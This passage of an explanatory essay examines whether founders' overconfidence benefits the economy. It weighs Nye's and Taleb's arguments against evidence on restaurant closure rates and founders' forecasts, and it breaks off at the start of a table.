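# Does entrepreneurs' overconfidence benefit the economy? Restaurant failure rates, market experiments and the case against perfect calibration

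## The argument that founders' overconfidence benefits the economy

Overconfidence means overrating one's abilities, one's chances or the precision of one's knowledge. Psychologists and economists have studied it in drivers, doctors and chief financial officers, and at length in entrepreneurs. Some economists and essayists argue that founders' overconfidence benefits everyone else, even though it looks like a mistake for the founders themselves, who often invest their own savings. In their view, people who overrate their chances open restaurants and companies that a more realistic person would not, and the public enjoys the few that succeed and learns from the many that fail. Restaurants are the usual example because they are numerous, familiar and reputed to fail often.

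Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Many new businesses fail.
2. Their founders overrated the chance of success.
3. That error causes entry: with accurate beliefs, some of these founders would never have started.
4. The extra businesses bring other people gains larger than the founders' losses.
5. An economy run by perfectly calibrated decision-makers would therefore be less dynamic.

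Each step in the argument could be false even if the earlier steps are true. Businesses might fail often even if their founders knew the odds, because a bet that loses nine times in ten can still be worth making. Founders who overrate their chances might have started a business even with an accurate estimate, because they wanted to be their own boss. And overconfidence might lead to many new businesses that benefit nobody.

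A spillover is a gain or loss that a venture causes for people other than its owners. Economic dynamism is the pace at which businesses and jobs appear, disappear and replace one another. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match outcomes. If a calibrated person gives each of many ventures a 30% chance of success, about 30% of them succeed.

Overconfidence covers three errors, and *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, has an example of each. Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success too high in absolute terms. In one survey of American entrepreneurs, a third put their chance of failing at zero. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others. Many of the 90% of drivers who think they are better than average must be making this error. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When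 professors at Duke University asked finance chiefs for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the next year's stock-market return, the return fell outside the range 67% of the time. Optimism is broader than overconfidence, and means rating the chances of a good outcome too high, whether or not the outcome depends on one's own skill. A restaurateur who wrongly expects the neighbourhood to boom is optimistic, even if she doesn't overplace herself by thinking she cooks better than her rivals.

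### Nye's lucky fools

The idea that an economy runs partly on illusion is at least as old as Adam Smith. The journalist Virginia Postrel, in Big Questions Online's *In Praise of Irrational Exuberance* (2010), recalls his story of a poor man's son who wears himself out getting rich so that he can enjoy a rest he could have had all along. Smith thought that this deception "keeps in continual motion the industry of mankind". The modern argument is about people who misjudge their chance of becoming rich, rather than how much they will enjoy it, as the poor man's son does.

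The economic historian John Nye (1991), in *Lucky fools and cautious businessmen*, came to that argument through a puzzle about Victorian Britain. The United States and Germany overtook the British economy, although British financial markets worked as well as those elsewhere and historians could find no evidence that British businessmen had invested unwisely. As Postrel reported in The New York Times' *A Vital Economy Suffers Fools Gladly* (2001), Nye's explanation was that British businessmen had been too prudent. A country where everyone takes only the bets with good odds, he reasoned, grows prosperous and then stagnates.

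Nye proposed to see the entrepreneur "as the valiant, but overoptimistic investor rather than the heroic seer". This departs from an older picture, which Postrel traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, of entrepreneurs as brilliant calculators who take risks that frighten other people and win often enough to cover the losses. In Nye's account, founders as a group lose money, because even the biggest winners earn too little to make up for what all the losers lost. Anyone who judged the odds correctly would have stayed out, including most of the eventual winners, who were lucky fools. The gains make up for the losses only when spillovers are counted: jobs, new technologies and whole industries in which more cautious firms can later make a safe living. Nye compared this to a lottery that is a bad bet for every player but benefits the public. He conceded that the argument does not justify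 real lotteries and limited the comparison to things like technological innovation.

The Victorian case is weak evidence. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in *Entrepreneurship and the Industrial Revolution in Britain*, notes serious doubts that the Victorian decline ever happened, and if it didn't, there is no decline for a shortage of fools to explain. Mokyr also notes that bold entrepreneurs may cause growth or may respond to opportunities that growth creates, which is a difficulty for every account of this kind. Nye avoids one standard objection, that Victorian businessmen chose rationally, because his argument builds on that fact. But his reading also requires that American and German founders were worse judges of their odds, and good judgement in Britain is not evidence of that.

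The theory does not depend on the example of Victorian Britain. Postrel's 2010 essay illustrates what the theory requires. A founder who stakes $1 million on a 1-in-10 chance of $10 million breaks even on average and may reasonably go ahead. Nye's lucky fool stakes $1 million on a 1-in-50 chance of $10 million. Fifty such ventures cost $50 million. On average, one succeeds and returns $10 million, so the founders together lose $40 million. Society comes out ahead only if each success brings other people more than $40 million, over four times what the successful founder received.

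The sum can take a general form. Let *c* be the stake, *p* the true chance of success and *R* the founder's return from a success. Let *S* be the net spillover from a success and *F* the net spillover from a failure, either of which may be negative. On average the venture benefits society when

*p*(*R* + *S*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *c*.

A founder who cares only about money looks just at *R*, and enters when she believes her chance of success is above *c*/*R*. In Postrel's example that threshold is 1 in 10, so the fool has to overestimate her chances at least fivefold to enter. There are 49 failures for every success, so their effects on other people add up. If each failure costs suppliers and landlords $100,000, the spillover that a success must bring rises from $40 million to $44.9 million. If each failure instead teaches other people something worth $100,000, the required spillover falls to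 $35.1 million.

The formula also reveals a gap in the theory. Overconfidence adds ventures whether or not they benefit other people, and nothing ties the size of a founder's error to the size of the spillover. A founder who is overconfident enough will stake $1 million on a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same $10 million. A success would then have to bring others $990 million for the expected total benefit to match the stake.

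Economists usually recommend a public subsidy for activities with good spillovers, but Nye doubted that one would work here, because a government knows no better than private people which businesses deserve the money, and interest groups would push it towards worse choices. Overconfident founders serve the same purpose as a subsidy, using their own resources. Kahneman also finds public support for small businesses an awkward question, because the state would be lending to people who will probably go bankrupt within a few years. Nye's objection is strongest against schemes in which the government must choose which firms to support. A tax break for every new firm, or gentler treatment of bankrupts, would avoid that choice, though it would attract hopeless ventures as well as promising ones, much as overconfidence does.

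### Taleb's restaurants

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, made restaurants the standard example in *Antifragile* (2012). The title is his word for things that gain from disorder rather than just withstand it, like the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew two heads whenever one was cut off. A system can be antifragile even if its members are not. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that each member follows a particular strategy and may die as a result, and that these deaths make the system stronger.

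Taleb argues that individual restaurants are fragile but that a town's restaurants as a group are antifragile because they compete, in a passage that the writer Derek Sivers copied into his notes on *Antifragile*. If no restaurant could fail, Taleb says, they would serve "nothing better than cafeteria food". *Salutary Failures*, published by Law & Liberty, quotes Taleb calling himself "an ingrate" towards the overconfident restaurateur who failed, because Taleb enjoys a nice meal while the ruined owner is probably eating canned tuna.

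Taleb and Nye reach the same conclusion but attribute the gain to different sources. For Nye, the public gains from the rare enormous success, the large *S* in the formula. A neighbourhood restaurant seldom founds an industry, so it is a rather poor example of his argument. For Taleb, the gain comes from the failures, *F*, because bad restaurants disappear and the survivors learn from them what not to do. However, part of the diner's benefit is a transfer from the owner. A failing restaurant may sell meals for less than they cost to provide, in which case the owner's savings pay for the customer's bargain, which adds nothing to the economy's total gain.

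The cafeteria is also the wrong comparison for step 5. It represents a trade in which nobody ever fails, but calibrated founders would still open restaurants wherever the odds justified the stake, and many of those would close. Taleb makes a good case that some failure improves the food. The cafeteria comparison does not show whether the food improves further when founders fail more often than they would with accurate beliefs.

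In a passage that the software blog Hacklines reproduces, Taleb welcomes overconfidence in individual founders "provided their failure does not impact others", a condition that admirers of the argument sometimes drop. He calls what he favours "local, but not global, overconfidence". Read literally, the condition is never met, because even a small restaurant that fails leaves suppliers unpaid and staff out of work. His other examples suggest he means that one failure should not cause others. In an article he adapted from the book, available in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, he contrasts restaurants and airlines, where each disaster makes the next customer better off, with banks, where each collapse weakens the rest. Debt makes the difference, because when a heavily indebted firm defaults, its lenders take fright and refuse credit to others. He argues that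 the technology companies that failed in 2000 had relied on shareholders' money, so their failures did not spread to the wider economy.

Some evidence from whole countries supports the condition. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* uses growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose country teams are led by mission chiefs, some more optimistic than others. Chance plays a part in which chief a country gets, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an optimistic forecast from the circumstances that produced it. Overly optimistic expectations led to economic contractions a few years later, apparently because the country took on too much debt. These are official forecasts rather than founders' expectations, but they show what can happen when a whole economy shares an error and borrows because of it. Nye was less worried about this, and told Postrel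 that crashes such as the dot-com bust were the side effect of a healthy process.

In *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a lecture at Stanford, Taleb (2013) gave another reason why a founder and society should see the same bet differently. No entrepreneur gets twenty tries in a lifetime, but society has many entrepreneurs and gets the combined result of all their tries. Overconfidence can therefore benefit the economy even without spillovers. Suppose the chance of turning $1 million into $10 million is 1 in 8. The bet is good on average but ruins seven founders out of eight, so a calibrated person with one set of savings might well refuse it. If many overconfident people accept it, total wealth rises. An investor who can spread money over many such ventures would get the same result without being overconfident, but she would have no reason to take the 1-in-50 bet.

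Taleb compared failed founders to soldiers who fall for the sake of the system. He said governments tend to rescue rotten corporations and should bail out the founders instead. Nye, by contrast, wanted fools to risk their own resources and not the public's. Taleb also argued that England had grown rich through tinkerers and then declined relative to other countries because it tried to replace them with government research policy. The two writers draw very different lessons from the same decline, which is one more reason not to rely on it as evidence.

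### The cost to the founder and the case of perfect calibration

Kahneman is more guarded, and regards optimism as widespread, stubborn and costly to the person who has it. When expert assessors told Canadian inventors that their projects were hopeless, 47% of the inventors carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. But Kahneman also writes that entrepreneurs' optimistic risk-taking "surely contributes to the economic dynamism of a capitalistic society". He borrows the phrase "optimistic martyrs" from Giovanni Dosi and Dan Lovallo for firms that fail but reveal new markets to more capable competitors. He does not measure this contribution to the economy, so his "surely" is a judgement.

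He imagines a woman who has just opened an Italian restaurant, and asks whether she would still have invested if she had looked up how often new restaurants close and taken the figure seriously. If many founders would not have invested, better calibration would mean fewer new businesses. A reader commenting on *Is Confidence Social?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argued that founders with rational expectations would start far fewer businesses, too few ideas would be tried, and innovation would suffer.

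That conclusion assumes more about calibration than the term implies. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region plan restaurants and that 300 of the plans would succeed. An adviser who gives every plan a 30% chance, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. A better-informed adviser gives 500 of the plans a 50% chance and the other 500 a 10% chance. If 250 of the stronger group and 50 of the weaker would succeed, she is calibrated too, and her advice is worth paying for. Forecasters call this ability to separate cases "resolution".

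What clients who care only about money then do depends on the prize:

| Return on a success | Clients of the base-rate adviser | Clients of the better-informed adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the stake | All 1,000 open; 300 succeed | 500 open; 250 succeed |
| Three times the stake | None open | 500 open; 250 succeed |

With the larger prize, a 30% chance is worth taking, so the base-rate adviser discourages nobody and the region loses no restaurants to calibration. With the smaller prize, the same advice stops all 1,000 from opening, including the 300 that would have done well, while better information lets half of the 1,000 plans go ahead. The argument for overconfidence is strongest in the lower left-hand cell, where the average plan loses money and only opening the restaurants can reveal which plans are good. Overconfident founders would open anyway, losing a tenth of their combined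 stakes, and the region would learn which 300 plans work. A calibrated investor who could own all 1,000 restaurants and profit from the lesson might pay for that experiment, but a calibrated founder with one restaurant and one set of savings would not, because most of the lesson's value would go to her competitors.

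## How often restaurants and other new businesses close

The first-year failure rates quoted for American restaurants range from about 1% to 90%. They differ mainly because some people count bankruptcies, some count closures and some count every change of owner, and because some follow new restaurants while others include all the restaurants in a city. The most careful estimate is that about 17% of new independent restaurants with table service close within a year, a slightly lower rate than for other service businesses. Half close within about four and a half years. Many new restaurants do close, as step 1 of the argument requires, but restaurants are not unusual in this.

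A closure is any end of a business, and a failure is a closure or sale caused by poor performance. Business registers seldom record why an owner left, so most researchers count closures and call them failures.

### The 90% claim

The 90% figure owes much of its fame to a television advertisement. In 2003 the chef Rocco DiSpirito, star of the NBC reality series *The Restaurant*, said in an American Express commercial that he was opening a new restaurant when "nine out of 10 restaurants fail in the first year". H.G. Parsa, who taught hospitality management at Ohio State University, spent three months looking for someone at the company who could give him a source. A spokesperson finally wrote that American Express had "not been able to track down a specific data source", according to *The Restaurant-Failure Myth* (Miller, 2011).

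The 90% figure is older than the advertisement, but it used to describe failures over three years rather than one. According to *The Real Failure Rate of Restaurants* (Muller and Woods, 1991), people in the trade then believed that 50% to 80% of new restaurants fail in their first year, half of the rest in the second and a third of the remainder in the third. If 70 of 100 restaurants fail in the first year, 30 are left, then 15 after the second year and 10 after the third. Muller and Woods could find no research to support even the three-year figure.

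Parsa's own reply, *Why Restaurants Fail* (2005, with Self and colleagues), tested the claim with a spreadsheet. It modelled a market of 1,500 restaurants where 10% of existing restaurants close each year and new openings equal 15% of the total. If nine in ten of the new ones fail, the market shrinks by 8.5% a year and has 254 restaurants left after twenty years. The American industry was in fact growing by 3% to 4% a year.

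Their other run, with a 30% failure rate, ended with 3,287 restaurants, but the same assumptions give growth of 0.5% a year and only 1,657 restaurants. Reaching 3,287 takes growth of 4% a year. This error doesn't undermine the case against the 90% figure, because an imagined town with 1,500 restaurants would need 2,025 openings every year for its market to grow by 3.5% a year while nine in ten newcomers failed.

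### The Columbus permits

Parsa and colleagues then obtained 2,439 restaurant permits from the health department of Columbus, Ohio, for 1996 to 1999. Restaurants there must renew the permit annually, and any change in legal ownership requires a new one. The department assigns a permanent number to each location and a separate number to each owner, so the researchers could see when a location changed hands. They counted every such change as a failure, so an owner who retired, sold at a profit or took on a partner could count as having failed.

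By this broad definition, 26.16% of the restaurants failed within one year and 59.74% within three. The three-year rate was only slightly higher for independent restaurants (61.4%) than for franchised chains (57.2%).

The article describes the failure rate as falling over time, from 26% in the first year to 19% in the second and 14% in the third. It fell because the researchers divided each year's exits by the original 2,439 restaurants, although the 638 that had gone in the first year could not fail again in the second. The hazard rate is instead the share of businesses still open at the start of a period that close during it. For the Columbus restaurants, closures have to include changes of owner. Calculated this way, the risk did not fall.

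The table below compares the Columbus figures with hazard rates calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survival figures for American businesses that were new in March 2013.

| Year | Columbus, share of the original total | Columbus, hazard rate | US accommodation and food services, hazard rate | All US private industries, hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 26.2% (638 of 2,439) | 17.5% | 20.4% |
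| 2 | 19.2% | 26.0% (469 of 1,801) | 12.1% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 26.3% (350 of 1,332) | 9.5% | 10.9% |

New businesses usually become less likely to close as they age, as the national columns show, so a rate that stays at 26% for three years suggests that the Columbus restaurants were not new. Ohio State University's *Restaurant Failure Rate Much Lower Than Commonly Assumed, Study Finds* gives further evidence, describing them as restaurants "operating in the city". It mentions that the researchers removed day-care centres, hospitals and grocery stores from the list, but not that they removed established restaurants.

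The number of permits is also far too large for one year's openings. Muller and Woods cite a national figure of one food outlet for every 528 people in 1989. At that ratio, 2,439 outlets would serve 1.3 million people. The permits almost certainly cover restaurants of every age, and "first year" means the first year of the study. The 26% is therefore the share of all the city's restaurants that closed or changed hands in a typical year, not the failure rate for new ones.

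Readers have nevertheless treated it as one, and similar confusion continues. *One Common Predictor of Restaurant Failure* (Daniels College of Business, University of Denver, 2019) compares Denver's restaurant failure rates with a national first-year average of 30%. The Denver rates stayed under 20% even in the 2008–09 recession and fell to 4.95% in 2012, but they appear to cover restaurants of all ages, while the national average covers only new ones.

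Changes of owner probably make up a large part of the Columbus total. Muller and Woods describe earlier work by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who followed restaurants in 18 Californian cities. Over three years, 14% closed and another 12% changed owner but stayed open. If the mix was the same in Columbus, only about 14% of its restaurants closed each year, and most of the other exits were restaurants that stayed open under a new owner.

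Muller and Woods followed new restaurants through ten years of Yellow Pages directories for Syracuse, New York, and two towns in North Carolina, and treated a restaurant as closed when its listing disappeared. About 27% closed in the first year, just under half within three years, 60% within five and just under 70% within ten. About three-quarters of the restaurants that survived five years also survived ten. The first-year figure is close to the Columbus one only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. The directories also miss any restaurant that opened and closed between two editions.

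Parsa and colleagues also reported a correlation of .99 between restaurant density and failure in Columbus, and suggested that city planners look for a saturation point. They measured density as the number of restaurants in a postal district and failure as the number that failed. A district with 315 restaurants will have more failures than one with 75 even if every restaurant runs the same risk, so the correlation doesn't show that there were more restaurants than the market could support at a profit (excess entry).

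The Columbus failure rates, however, show no sign that crowding made restaurants fail. The rate was 61% (193 of 315) in the district with the most restaurants and 71% (53 of 75) in the smallest of the ten districts that the article lists. Across all ten, the correlation between the number of restaurants and the failure rate is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few districts.

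The closure rates also offer little support for Taleb's cafeteria example. Buffets and cafeterias had a three-year closure rate of 38%, against 87% for Mexican restaurants, but this is weak evidence that duller food makes a safer business. The article does not give the number of restaurants in each category, and some of its percentages could come from very small groups. For example, 5 closures among 13 cafeterias would produce the published 38.46%.

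### Independent restaurants in the western states

Payroll records are a better source than permits or directories because almost every American employer has to report its staff for unemployment insurance. Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, used these reports for eight western states from 1992 to 2011. Tian Luo worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Philip Stark is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. They compared 81,000 full-service restaurants (those with table service) with 1.8 million other service businesses. They left out firms with more than one location, which excluded chains.

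In their data, a business counts as opening in the first quarter in which it has employees and as closing after the last. Moving to a new address does not count as closing. Many of the restaurants were still open in 2011, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make restaurants look shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lived ones would be missing.

Luo and Stark dealt with this by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the shares of businesses that survive each successive period:

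survival to period *t* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *d* is the number of businesses that close in a period and *n* is the number at risk of closing, so each *d*/*n* is a hazard rate. When researchers can no longer observe a business, it drops out of *n*, which statisticians call censoring.

Luo and Stark also stopped observing a restaurant when its owner changed, whereas Parsa and colleagues counted the change as a failure. Suppose 100 restaurants open and 20 close in the first year. Another 20 are sold at the end of that year, which leaves 60 under observation, and 15 of those close in the second year. Luo and Stark's method would put the estimated chance of surviving two years at 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. Parsa and colleagues' method would give 45%, because only 45 of the 100 restaurants are still open under their first owners. Assuming that all 20 sold restaurants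 stayed open would give 65%.

The 60% estimate is accurate only if the restaurants that change owners would otherwise have faced the same risk of closing as the rest. It is too optimistic if owners tend to sell when business is bad, and too pessimistic if buyers seek out thriving restaurants. Luo and Stark had to assume that neither tendency was strong.

They found that 17% of the restaurants closed in their first year, compared with 19% of the other service businesses. The median restaurant lasted 4.5 years, compared with 4.25 for the others. Limited-service restaurants, where customers order at a counter, had a shorter median life of 3.75 years. Some other common businesses had even shorter median lives, including janitorial firms at 3 years and custom programming firms at 3.25. Lawyers' offices had a median of 7.5 years, and more than half of dentists' offices were still open after 19.5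 years.

Small restaurants do slightly worse than these averages. Among businesses that started with five or fewer employees, the median restaurant lasted 3.75 years, compared with 4 years for other service businesses. Restaurants that started with more than 20 employees outlasted other businesses of that size by about nine months, and they account for restaurants' overall advantage. Someone who puts her savings into a small bistro is closer to the founder Taleb and Kahneman have in mind, but even her risk of failure is far below nine in ten.

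Luo and Stark's quarterly figures also show why the first year is a poor test of a business. The risk of closing was fairly low at first, rose in the second year and then declined. One explanation is that most businesses can last a year on the money they started with, however badly they are doing.

### The newest official figures

National figures are more recent but combine restaurants with bars and hotels. The loan-comparison company LendingTree used BLS data up to March 2025 in *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*. Each row of the table covers a different group of businesses, which opened in the year to March 2024, March 2020 or March 2015.

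| Closed after | Accommodation and food services | All private industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 years | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| 10 years | 58.4% | 65.3% |

Accommodation and food had the second-lowest first-year closure rate of the 19 industries in the analysis, after agriculture. The information industry had the highest, at 28.4%. The businesses in the five-year row opened just before the pandemic, yet 59% of those in accommodation and food were still open in 2025, compared with a five-year survival rate of 55% for those that were new in March 2013. Across all industries, the five-year survival rate was almost the same for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 (51.6%; Axios, 2025) as for those that opened the following year (51.4%).

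These tables probably overstate how long independent restaurants survive. They count establishments, or individual places of business, so a new branch of a burger chain counts as an opening just as a family's first café does. Luo and Stark note that businesses with several locations survive longer. *New business establishments* (2005), an older Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis that left out branches, reports that 65% of new leisure and hospitality firms survived two years and 44% survived four, slightly below the average for all industries.

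Even that disadvantage is small. *Do economic or industry factors affect business survival?* (2012), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, likewise found that food service businesses were no more likely to fail than those in manufacturing, retail or construction.

The official method also misses the quickest closures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency compares each March with the one before, and by definition an establishment cannot close while it is in the "less than one year" group. A restaurant that opens in May and closes the following January appears in neither March count. For restaurants that survive to their first March, the "first year" begins then, when they may already have been open for eleven months. Luo and Stark's quarterly records therefore measure the chance that a restaurant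 will close before its first anniversary more directly than the 14.7% figure does.

The average closure rate for all industries depends partly on which establishments an agency counts. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that by 2023 the BLS counted about 1.6 million more private establishments than the Census Bureau did. The BLS includes many more providers of services to elderly and disabled people, and it lists more establishments for many firms. Comparing restaurants with individual industries avoids part of this problem. In LendingTree's figures, 15.6% of new shops and 20.3% of new construction businesses closed in the first year, so restaurants still look ordinary.

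Survival figures from other countries can look much worse because they count different kinds of businesses. In Statistics Norway's *Survival rate of newly established enterprises*, 48.5% of the enterprises founded in 2010 survived one year, and 30.9% of those founded in 2006 survived five. The American tables begin when a business first has employees, while the Norwegian ones count enterprises, which probably include many one-person businesses that never hired anyone. The Norwegian tables also give no separate figure for restaurants, so they can't be used to tell whether restaurants there are riskier than American ones.

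### Why some sources report about 1%

At the other extreme from American Express, the market-research company Datassential announced that only 0.9% of American restaurants failed in their first year in 2025. Its *Restaurant Failure Rate Plunges in 2025* attributes the drop to better technology, training and market research, but its own five-year figures suggest a simpler explanation.

| Year | First-year failure rate | Five-year failure rate |
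|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| 2022 | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| 2023 | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| 2024 | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The two rates converge and are identical in 2025. This would happen if each row covered the restaurants that opened in that year and the company counted closures only up to the time of writing. Restaurants that opened in 2025 had not yet had a full year in which to close, so both columns would contain the same few months of closures. Datassential refers to openings "so far this year", which confirms that 2025 had not ended. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this mistake because it does not count a restaurant that has been open for three months as having survived a year.

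Incomplete follow-up cannot explain Datassential's older figures, which put first-year closure rates for 2018 to 2020 at about 5%, less than a third of Luo and Stark's 17%. The likely cause is how the company finds restaurants. Its staff check review sites, delivery services, social media and restaurants' own websites, where owners or customers report closures. A restaurant that closes within months may never have been listed, and one that has closed may stay listed as open until somebody reports it. The company's five-year rates for those years, at 30% to 33%, are much closer to the official ones, as expected if the missing closures are mostly early ones.

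An older figure of about 1% a year came from the credit-reporting firm Dun & Bradstreet, which recorded 106 failures for every 10,000 eating and drinking places. According to Ohio State University, the firm counted only businesses that went bankrupt or closed with unpaid debts. This narrow definition excluded restaurants whose owners lost their life savings but paid every supplier.

### Closure, failure and mistaken entry

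A single failure rate can include restaurants that closed for very different reasons. Parsa and colleagues' students interviewed a convenience sample of 20 owners of successful restaurants and 20 whose restaurants had failed. One woman sold hers because she felt guilty about missing her children's early years. The owners of a successful nightclub spent more than $1.5 million turning an old bank into a fine-dining restaurant, although they knew nothing about running one and had set aside no money for marketing. It closed in less than a year, with debts of more than $5 million. Both would have counted as failures in the Columbus data, although only the nightclub owners look overconfident.

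Miller cites a 2003 report by an economist at the Small Business Administration, which found that a third of closed businesses had been financially successful when they closed. Some owners had sold a viable firm and others had retired. Closure rates can therefore overstate failure. They can also understate it, because a restaurant can stay open for ten years while paying its owner less than she would have earned working for somebody else.

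Other closures result from events the founder could hardly have predicted. Muller and Woods found that failures rose after the recession of the early 1980s and after a large local employer opened or closed. Their early results also suggested that more restaurants opened in the two years after local layoffs. Some of those founders may have opened a restaurant because they had lost a job, whatever they thought of their chances of success.

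Closure rates also don't measure the size of the loss. In Dun & Bradstreet's records for 1996, failed eating and drinking places had average liabilities of $141,058, compared with $375,516 for all failed retail businesses. These figures give a rough idea of the harm to lenders, landlords and suppliers, which is part of the spillover *F* in the earlier formula. They leave out the owner's savings and unpaid work. The records also cover only businesses that left debts behind, so the figures overstate creditors' average loss from a closure.

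Whether opening a restaurant was a mistake depends on the return as well as the odds of survival. Suppose, for simplicity, that a restaurant that lasts five years pays off and one that closes sooner loses the whole stake. At the official five-year closure rate of 40.7%, founders break even on average if success returns about 1.7 times their stake. If 90% failed, success would have to return ten times the stake, and almost any neighbourhood restaurant would be a bad bet. The exaggerated 90% figure therefore makes founders look more foolish than the evidence warrants, but closure records don't cover profits, so they can't show that founders were right to open.

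Closure rates also don't measure founders' beliefs. Only surveys of founders can do that, and whether those beliefs look overconfident depends on the base rate used for comparison. A restaurateur who gave herself an 80% chance of lasting a year would have seemed wildly overconfident to anyone who believed the American Express advertisement, but slightly too pessimistic by Luo and Stark's figures.

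## What founders expect and why failure alone does not prove overconfidence

Founders usually rate their chances of success well above the base rate, and studies that follow them over time mostly find that their forecasts were too high on average. Yet many new businesses would fail even if every founder judged the odds correctly, so a high failure rate is not evidence of overconfidence.

### What new owners say about their chances

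Kahneman's figure that a third of entrepreneurs saw no chance of failing comes from Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). In May 1985 they asked 2,994 new owners of American small businesses, "What are the odds of your business succeeding?", on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10. The average answer was 8.1, and 81% of owners picked 7 or more. When they gave the odds for "any business like yours", the average was 5.9 and only 39% picked 7 or more.

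The owners answered the survey after they had committed to their businesses. The median respondent had owned the business for 12 months, and about 30% had bought an existing one. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, and Cooper and colleagues thought that this explained much of the optimism. The survey therefore doesn't record what founders believed when they decided to open, and step 3 of the argument, that overconfidence causes entry, depends on that belief.

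The question also didn't define "succeeding" or set a date. If owners meant staying open for another year, 81% was slightly too low, since about 87% of American businesses that survive their first year also survive their second. If they meant lasting five years, 81% was too high, but by how much depends on the benchmark. Cooper and colleagues used 50% at most, because earlier research suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last five years under the same owner. But most of the owners they surveyed had already got through the riskiest months. In LendingTree's recent figures for all industries, roughly two-thirds of businesses that survive one year are still open after five, which would make 81% too high by about 15 percentage points rather than 30.

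Two of the results seem to reflect badly on the owners' forecasts under almost any definition of overconfidence. The owners who called success certain were calibrated only if every one of them succeeded. Optimism was also almost unrelated to preparation, since education, experience, starting capital and six other characteristics together explained 1% of the variation in owners' answers. Cooper and colleagues admit that the earlier research linking those characteristics to success was patchy, but well-informed forecasts should have varied with them more than this.

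Surveys in other countries show that confidence and entry are closely linked. *I think I can, I think I can* (Koellinger, Minniti and Schade, 2005) used 2001 interviews with more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. Among entrepreneurs, 81% believed they had the knowledge, skill and experience to start a business, compared with 32% of everyone else. The share of the whole population who believed this ranged from 11% in Japan to about 55% in Hungary and Argentina. Koellinger and colleagues judged this range too wide to reflect real differences in ability. People setting up a business were also more confident than those who had run one for years.

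Sensible choices would produce some of this. If people with the skills are the ones who start businesses, entrepreneurs should be more confident than other people. The greater confidence of beginners is harder to explain that way, because experience ought to weed out the unskilled and teach the rest. But the interviewers asked a yes-or-no question about skills and did not check the answers against results, so the survey can't show how much of the confidence was misplaced. In the later version of the study, published in 2007, new businesses were less likely to survive in countries where people were more confident. That may be a sign of overconfidence, but countries differ in many other ways that affect survival.

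### Forecasts matched to outcomes

A better test compares founders' forecasts with their own results. Gavin Cassar did this in 2010 with 386 Americans who were trying to start a business. On average they gave themselves an 81% chance of having an operating business, but five years later only 185 of them (48%) had one.

Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, argue that even this gap need not reflect bias. Of the 386 people, 214 opened a business, and 86% of those were still operating at the end. Some had already written business plans or worked in the industry by the first interview. Chwolka and Raith suggest that people with discouraging information had already dropped out by then, and that the 81% forecast was, if anything, a little low for those who remained.

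This defence doesn't work for the group as a whole, because good information can't raise a calibrated group's average forecast above its average result unless an unforeseen shock, such as a recession, hits everyone. Suppose the 214 people who later opened had all said 86%. For the overall average to be 81%, the 172 who never opened would have had to say 74% on average, and none of them had a business five years later.

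The better defence is that people may have answered a different question. Someone still looking for premises might take "Will it be operating?" to mean "Will it be operating if I open it?" If so, 81% was a reasonable answer, at least for the plans that went ahead.

Much larger and newer data show the same split between people who open a business and people who don't. Dinlersoz and Ma (2026), in *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, matched 17 million American business applications to their outcomes. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in the first year, mainly because many expected to hire and never did. Those who expected to hire and did usually hired more people than they had forecast.

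The underestimates don't show that successful founders are modest, because sorting even calibrated applicants by outcome makes the successful ones look pessimistic and the others optimistic. An applicant with an even chance of hiring ten people or nobody would sensibly write down five. If her business opens, she will have guessed five too few, and if it doesn't, five too many. Only the average over all applicants is a fair test, and on average they were too optimistic, though they too may have described the business they planned to run if it went ahead.

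Established owners also forecast badly, but their errors are mostly random. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2022), in *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts*, paid 7,463 American entrepreneurs for accurate sales forecasts and checked them against payment records. Only 13% came within 10% of their actual sales for the next three months. Bias accounted for 7.3% of the mean squared error and noise for the other 92.7%. These are shares of squared error, so the bias was about 27% of a typical error (the square root of 0.073). An owner whose forecasts typically miss by $10,000 would be off by about $2,700 in the same direction on average. The later version, *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), describes the bias as over-optimism and also finds overprecision. These owners were predicting next quarter's sales at a business they already ran, which should be easier than predicting whether a new one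 will last.

### How unbiased founders can fail half the time

If founders' judgement is mostly noisy, many will fail even if they are unbiased. Hogarth and Karelaia based a general objection to the research on overconfidence on this point in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*.

Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of opening a restaurant and 200 of them have the skill to succeed. Each gets a signal about her ability, perhaps from running a market stall for a summer, and the signal is right 80% of the time. People with a good signal open a restaurant and the rest stay out.

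| | Good signal, opens | Bad signal, stays out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
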